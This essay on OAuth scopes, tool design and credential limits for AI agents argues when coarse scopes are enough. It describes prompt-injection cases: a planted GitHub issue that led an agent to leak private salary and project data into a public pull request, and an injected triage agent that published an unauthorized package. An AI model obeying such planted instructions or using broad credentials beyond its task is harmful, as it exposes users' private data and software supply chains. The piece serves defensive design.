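The researchers set up a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones, then planted an instruction in a public issue. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request, a proposed change to the game that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

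Invariant Labs found no flaw in the code of GitHub's MCP server. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account, which is why the agent could reach the private repositories. The agent had a broadly scoped access token, but Invariant Labs doesn't say whether the user granted it through an OAuth consent screen or created it by hand in GitHub's settings. The case is therefore evidence about broad tokens in general, not OAuth grants specifically.

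A token limited to the public repository would have been enough for the user's request and prevented the leak. Invariant Labs recommends restricting agents to the repositories they need and suggests a rule that allows only one repository per session. (The company sells software that enforces such rules.) Approval prompts may not help much, because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, according to Invariant Labs. GitHub later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys, but these scans would probably not have caught a salary.

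In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A narrower GitHub token can cut off access to the private data, because access can be granted per repository. Gmail's scopes don't divide a mailbox in this way, so all three elements remain in the plumber task.

The Invariant Labs attack affected only the researchers' own data, but Kanchi cites a case with outside victims. An agent that sorted issues for Cline, a coding tool with millions of users, shared credentials with the system that published new versions. A prompt injection compromised the agent and led to the release of an unauthorized package. Sorting issues doesn't require permission to publish, so a separate, narrower credential could have prevented the release even after an attacker controlled the agent.

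## The case that coarse scopes are enough when tools are well designed

A narrower credential could have kept the Cline agent from releasing a package. So could a tool that only labels issues, provided the agent had no other way to use the credential. People who consider coarse scopes adequate prefer the second remedy. They reject the seventh premise, that nothing behind the scope check reliably makes up for the excess in a grant. At its strongest, their argument has four premises of its own:

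1. A scope sets an outer limit on what a client may do for a user. It was never meant to describe the task.
2. The service has to decide on each request anyway, using information that the authorization server lacks.
3. Asking users to approve finer permissions takes up their attention without telling them much.
4. Developers can restrict the agent through its tools, down to the message, the recipient or the amount.

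If these hold, the excess permissions in a grant are harmless in normal operation because no tool uses them. In the earlier notation, the footprint *A(F)* can be large as long as *P*, the set of operations the agent can issue, is small. Most people who have argued for parts of this view added reservations.

### Scopes as an outer limit

Vittorio Bertocci, an architect at the identity company Auth0, defended the first two premises long before agents used OAuth. In *On The Nature of OAuth2’s Scopes* (2018), he argues that a scope can only reduce what an application may do on a user's behalf and never gives it a right that the user lacks.

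In Microsoft's mail interface, for example, an application with the scope `Mail.Read` can list the messages of user A, who approved it. If it uses the same token to request user B's messages, the server refuses. `Mail` names a type of resource, and only the request specifies which mailbox, so the server has to check the scope together with the user's identity and the requested mailbox.

Bertocci also explains why tokens shouldn't list individual documents. If they did, the authorization server would need a current record of every document and everyone's rights to it, and a program that makes thumbnails for a folder would need a new token for each file. Unix and Windows avoid this problem by keeping the access rules with each file and checking them when a program opens it.

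This is a good reason to make the decision at the service, but services may still check too little when the request comes from an agent. When an agent requests the letter from the user's doctor, the mail server confirms that the user may read it. That check protects other users from the agent, but not the user whose mail it is reading. Limiting the agent to ten messages requires another rule, which defenders of coarse scopes would put in the tool.

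### The IETF discussions of July 2025

In a discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, Clinton Bunch proposed standard scopes for mail, calendars and contacts. Every provider currently invents its own, so developers write each provider's scopes into their code and support only a dozen or so large companies. A few broad scopes with the same names everywhere could let one mail program work with any provider. Finer scopes that differ between providers would make this harder.

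The replies were unfavourable. Warren Parad wanted a permission to change or delete only the items that the application itself had created, and wanted to share one calendar at a time. "Using OAuth scopes alone for this access, is the part that is wrong," Parad wrote. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services cited Bertocci's article, but concluded that the proposal should use Rich Authorization Requests. Lodderstedt (2025), in *Standardized OAuth 2.0 Scopes for Mail, Calendar, and Contact Access*, agreed, because the server needs to know which calendar the client means. (Lodderstedt is a co-author of the Rich Authorization Requests standard.)

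*OAuth Groupware Auth* (2025), a draft from the same month, combines the two approaches. It defines three broad scopes as a baseline for simple clients and leaves finer limits to a Rich Authorization Request. A client that requests the mail scope without a Rich Authorization Request gets full access.

The other discussion concerned AAuth, a proposal by Jonathan Rosenberg and Patrick White that is separate from Dick Hardt's later protocol of the same name. According to the slides *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, the aim was to replace agents' powerful service accounts with tokens for individual users, including users who reach the agent by phone. The agent would collect personal details from the caller and exchange them for a token. White (2025), in *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, also wanted services to describe their scopes in plain language so that a model could choose among them.

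Lombardo answered with a flow built from existing parts. Alice phones a support agent to renew an insulin prescription. The agent works out the scopes from her request and sends them to the authorization server in a Rich Authorization Request. The server asks Alice to approve on her own device, and the agent receives a token only after she does. Nick Watson of Google agreed that existing standards seemed to meet the need. In *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, Parecki (2025) suggested treating an agent as "just a piece of software with a custom non-browser UI".

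These comments support OAuth as a basis for agents, but only Bunch's proposal supports coarse scopes. Lombardo's flow requests consent for one particular task. The main objection to AAuth was its use of personal details as a kind of password, not the breadth of its scopes.

Later documents take similar positions. Kasselman and Lombardo's *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) applies existing standards to agents and looks for gaps in them. Hardt's *AAuth* (2026), a rival protocol, acknowledges that where static scopes and the rest of OAuth work well, "they remain the right choice".

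### What finer consent asks of users

In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will produce the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent may make hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. South expects that an analyst who had to approve each call would soon approve them all without reading them. He proposes that the resource server enforce limits set beforehand, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets.

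Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope with "relatively coarse granularity" for the same reason. But they keep finer control as an optional extension and say it would provide the best security, especially in cloud systems.

South also qualifies his support for using existing OAuth with agents that work within one trust domain. In his example, a company's assistant reads customer records, updates a project tool and searches an internal knowledge base. Administrators manage the permissions centrally, so employees don't have to approve each tool. Yet one of the white paper's best practices is that agents "should not be granted broad access to protected resources".

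A single trust domain also doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a CFO connects an agent to a company chat channel. A colleague asks a question, and the agent answers with salary figures that only the CFO may see. South points out that OAuth was designed for software acting for one person and has no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may read.

The third premise of the case for coarse scopes is only partly right. Hundreds of questions would be a burden, but neither South nor Zhu and colleagues tested how people respond to them. In the OAuthHub study, participants refused narrow requests much less often than broad ones.

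### Ways to make tools narrower than scopes

The simplest measure is to replace general tools with narrow ones. A tool that accepts any Gmail request lets the agent do everything its scopes allow, whereas a tool that takes no arguments can be limited to listing unread mail. Each argument multiplies the number of possible calls, so a tool that takes one of ten message numbers and one of seven weekdays allows 70 different calls. The tool server must also enforce the restriction. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) warns that hiding a tool from the agent achieves little if the server still accepts calls to it.

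The agent must also be unable to bypass the tools, so the credential should stay on the server. MiniScope keeps it there and gives the agent only a session token that works nowhere else. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the agent could receive the real credential, it could submit a harmless plan to obtain it and then make other calls directly. An instruction hidden in an email also can't make the model reveal a credential it never receives.

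For actions that are hard to undo, a tool can prepare a draft and leave the last step to the user, as Google's Gmail server did in August. The user then sees the recipient and the text before anything goes out. This works well for a single reply, but someone with fifty drafts to check may send them without reading them.

When the permitted values are known, ordinary code can check the arguments and refuse a payment above $100 or a payout to an account that isn't on an approved list, as Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate does. Such checks need to cover totals as well as single payments. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and identified limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

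Users can also separate reading from writing by connecting a mailbox twice, once with `gmail.readonly` and once with `gmail.send`. An agent that summarises newsletters would get only the reading connection. This also limits the damage from a stolen token, since each token carries one scope. But the plumber task needs both connections, and an agent with both can read the doctor's letter through one and send it through the other.

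A stricter version gives the two connections to separate models. The model that reads the mail can pass on only a message number and a weekday, and the model that writes the reply never receives the emails. A hidden instruction in an email could still change the day or the choice of message, but it couldn't get private text into the reply.

### Google's per-file scope

Google Drive's `drive.file` scope limits an application to files it creates and files the user has opened with it or selected in a file picker. The user can therefore give the application access to more files without granting another scope.

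If a user with 5,000 files in Drive selects the plumber's quote, the agent can open that one file instead of all 5,000. By choosing a file, the user authorizes access precisely without having to interpret a permission. Like a capability, the choice identifies the file and gives access to it. The scope is also close to what Parad wanted for calendars, although it covers files the user selects as well as those the application created.

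`drive.file` suits tasks where the user can select the file or the agent creates it. The agent can file the plumber's new quote because it creates that file. It can't compare that quote with last year's until the user finds and selects the old one, because it can't search files it has no access to. Selected files also accumulate, and an instruction hidden in one could lead the agent to alter another. Gmail has no comparable scope for agents that connect from outside.

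### The plumber's offer behind two tools

A developer can provide something similar for Gmail in a tool server. Suppose the server holds a token for `gmail.modify`, which is broader than the minimal pair of scopes, and offers the agent two tools:

- `list_unread` takes no arguments. The first time the agent calls it in a task, the server selects the ten latest unread messages and numbers them. Later calls return the same ten.
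- `draft_reply` takes a message number and a text. The server looks up the sender of that message and saves a draft to that address, which the user can send.

The server has to record which ten messages it selected. If it selected ten unread messages again on every call and marked them as read, the agent could work through all the unread mail by calling the tool repeatedly.

The table compares this design with the minimal scopes behind general-purpose tools, for the example mailbox of 20,000 messages.

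| | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, general tools | `gmail.modify`, two narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agent can open | 20,000 | 10 |
| Addresses the agent can write to | Any | 10 at most |
| Emails the agent can send without the user | No limit | 0 |
| Messages a thief with the token can open | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Messages a thief with the token can move to the trash | 0 | 20,000 |

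The number of messages the agent can read but doesn't need falls from 19,990 to zero, even though its server holds a broader scope. As long as the system works as designed, the choice of tools matters far more here than the choice among Gmail's scopes, but the minimal pair of scopes is safer if someone steals the token.

An attacker who sent one of the ten emails could still get the agent to quote the other nine in a reply, but the reply would be a draft, so the user would have a chance to notice the quoted emails before sending it.

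The developer could close this gap by replacing `draft_reply` with `accept_offer`, which takes a message number and a weekday and writes a standard sentence. The agent would then have 70 possible replies, none of which could contain text from another email. It might still accept the wrong offer or day. It also couldn't ask the plumber to bring a long ladder, and the developer would need another tool for the next errand.

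### An experiment at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, tested a more general version of this approach. Their system sits between the agent and the services and holds the credential. For each call, it goes through these steps:

1. A connector translates the call into an action, a resource and arguments that a policy can refer to.
2. The system applies two policies. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it.
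3. The system refuses the call, holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent, or permits it, sometimes with a narrower query or fewer records.
4. When the service responds, the system removes or masks protected records and fields before the model sees them.

The last step lets an agent read a bug report without seeing a password that somebody pasted into it, which an ordinary scope can't do.

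The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system for handling requests within companies. Some tasks included attacks that adapted to the agent's responses. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials failed when only the prompt restrained the agents, compared with 0.2% when the system also checked their calls. When each cluster of tasks counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9).

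The checks also reduced the share of requests the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 points in the weighted comparison, which suggests that many of the lost completions had broken a rule. Some information still leaked. Four answers reconstructed a protected value that the model had never received, and in another trial the agent learned something from the number of records left after filtering.

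The experiment is good evidence that checks behind a broad credential can make up for much of the unneeded access it grants, so the seventh premise is too strong as a general claim. But the researchers wrote the policies before the trials, so the results don't show how well people could write policies for tasks they hadn't anticipated. The evaluation also left out lasting human approvals, limits on totals and the production system's controls on write operations. These matter most for an agent that sends emails or payments.

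### When tools no longer contain the agent

This depends on the agent having no other route to the service. A shell, which lets the agent run commands on a computer, often provides one. If the shell can read a file containing the mail token, the agent can send the token to Gmail directly and use everything the scope allows. A tool that sends arbitrary web requests with the token attached has the same effect. In both cases *P* becomes about as large as *A(F)*, and only a narrower grant helps.

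Even a narrower OAuth grant may not help if the agent uses a browser. If the user is signed in to Gmail, the agent can click whatever the user can click, without an OAuth token. South notes that such agents bypass API controls and that a website can hardly tell them from the user. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal he describes, the platform running an agent would sign the agent's web requests. A website could then recognise the agent, but its operator would still have to decide what to let the agent do. Zhu and colleagues consider it unclear how best to limit browser agents' permissions.

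The argument is also weaker when another company runs the tool server. The user grants the server access to the mailbox, and the server's tools determine how much of that access the agent gets. A dishonest or careless operator could read all 20,000 messages even if the agent can see only ten, or could later add a more powerful tool under the same grant. MiniScope's guarantee depends on tools doing what they claim, so that a tool for reading email doesn't delete it. Zhu and colleagues exclude services that don't behave as documented, although they say that one bad service can't compromise the others connected to the agent.

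Well-designed tools give no protection once tokens are stolen, because the thief doesn't use the tools. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens queried the customers' Salesforce records directly, so narrower tools in Drift's chat agent would have made no difference. Keeping credentials on the tool server protects them from the model but can put many users' tokens in one place. The server in the plumber example should therefore hold the narrowest scopes its tools can work with, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, instead of `gmail.modify`. The tools would work just as well, and a thief could no longer move messages to the trash.

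Finally, tasks may cross organisations. South describes a financial adviser agent that collects data from a user's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single company manages identities and permissions for all three. An OAuth extension called token exchange could let the agent present one organisation's token to another and receive a new token that still identifies the user and the client. But the new token doesn't include limits written into the bank's tool. Even if each company's tools are well designed, the agent could still copy a bank balance into a message on the investment platform, where the bank has no control.

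*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a later version of Hardt's proposal, gives every agent a cryptographic identity that any organisation can verify without registering the agent first. A service can then identify which agent is calling, but it still needs a rule for what that agent may do.

### Whether tools only move the problem

Critics of coarse scopes can answer that the two-tool mail server still uses fine-grained authorization, which its developer has written into the server's code. Its rule that replies may go only to the senders of ten particular messages is a permission that specifies recipients, which Gmail's scopes don't do. Surapani and colleagues likewise want an authorization decision at every tool call.

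Defenders of coarse scopes can accept this description. Bertocci argued that detailed authorization decisions belong near the resource, and a tool server is one place to make them. The remaining dispute is about where limits work best, which has practical consequences.

| Where the limit is | User can see it at consent | Still applies if someone steals the token | Can depend on what the agent finds |
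|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy attached to the token | If the consent screen shows it | Yes, if the service enforces it | Only in ways the policy anticipates |
| Code in the tool server | Usually not | No | Yes |

*AI Agent Authorization* (2026), an internet draft, has the client send a policy in a Rich Authorization Request. For example, the policy might let the agent add an item to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The authorization server returns the policy details with the access token, and the resource server applies them to each request, so someone who stole the token could not raise the limit. Millstone and colleagues agree that Rich Authorization Requests help when the authorization server has information about the agent's assignment and every service can enforce the result. They put their checks at the tool boundary because the credentials agents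 receive in practice often allow far more than the assignment requires.

Moving the limits into tools can also recreate scope explosion. Having a separate tool for each action, such as accepting offers, changing appointments or querying invoices, would soon produce a long list. Tools are easier to add than scopes, since a developer doesn't have to wait for Google to define them or ask every user to consent again, but this means the agent's powers can grow without the user's approval. If the developer instead makes the tools general enough to handle any errand, most of the excess authority returns.

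### When each side is right

Coarse scopes are adequate when the developer knows the kinds of task in advance and can give each one a tool with few arguments. The agent must have no other access to the service, and the user or company must already trust whoever runs the tool server with the whole grant. A company assistant that looks up an order and drafts an answer for an employee to send can meet these conditions. Even then, short-lived tokens and the narrowest scopes that fit the tools take little effort and limit the damage if a token is stolen.

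The critics are right about a general assistant that has a shell, connects to unfamiliar servers or must find out during the task whom to write to or pay. Its developer can't write the necessary limits beforehand, so some other part of the system has to set them once the details are known. For the plumber's reply, the agent can prepare a draft so that the user sees the address before the email goes out. An agent that has to send a hundred such replies overnight needs a rule that can be applied without the user's review.
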